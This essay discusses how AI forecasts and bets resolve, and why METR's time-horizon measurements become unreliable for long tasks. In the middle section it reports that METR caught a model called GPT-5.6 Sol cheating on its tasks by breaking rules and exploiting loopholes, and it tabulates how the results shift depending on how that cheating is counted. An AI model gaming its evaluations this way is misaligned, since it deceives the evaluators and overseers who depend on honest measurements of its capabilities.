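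According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the same list by the end of 2025, before the bet came due. Predictions like this help because the bet has only one threshold. If AI had solved two tasks by the end of 2025 and five by the end of 2026, both men could have seen its progress before either had to pay.

The same collection shows how much the wording matters. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The evaluator marked this prediction false without qualification. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The evaluator marked that "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities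 made it difficult to judge.

Some people won't bet on vague terms. The market on "weak AGI" was to be settled by whether industry experts agreed that AI had reached it. One commenter wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased.

### When METR's time horizon ran out

Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. But METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using, so even her original forecast was beyond what METR could measure well.

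METR's time-horizon estimates become unreliable beyond the length of its longest tasks. Suppose the ten longest tasks in the suite each take people 16 hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever tasks double in length. If the model completes five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. Six successes give it 24 hours, eight give it 64, and nine give it 144. Once a model does well on the longest tasks, one or two results determine whether its estimated horizon is a few days or a few weeks.

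METR then reported a second problem in June 2026. It had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its test more often than any other public model it had run on the same software (METR, 2026). METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). R&D World gives the test result under that rule and two others.

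| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Each way of handling the cheating attempts also has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval for that figure is so wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

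Sol would have failed a 24-hour criterion under METR's usual rule and passed it under either of the other two. A forecaster who had predicted "a 50% horizon of 24 hours" and named the test and the date, but not the rule, could therefore choose her answer after seeing the result. An opponent could insist on METR's usual rule, which was public beforehand and gives 11.3 hours. But METR itself doesn't trust that number, and it would be odd to treat it as strong evidence that AI had slowed down.

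Cotra's forecast allowed for a failed measurement, though not for cheating. She wrote in January that her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, probably around 40 hours in reality, and that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours.

The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty with a longer horizon. In February it calculated that, for AI to keep up with its scenario, the 80% horizon should reach about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, far beyond what METR's tasks could then measure. The project later came to prefer coding uplift, which has a clearer threshold but is harder to measure because there is no agreed method.

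New tasks can extend the range that a test measures, but they don't make every old forecast resolvable. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Forecasters who set a criterion in hours therefore have to name the version of the task suite, and they should say how they will convert the criterion if METR replaces that version before the deadline.

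She can also set her threshold within the range that the test can still measure reliably. Sol's horizon was above eight hours however METR counted the cheating, so a threshold of eight hours would have given a clear answer. The 80% horizon also stays measurable for longer, because a model reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks than it does 50%. The expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours could be checked, and it turned out to be badly wrong.
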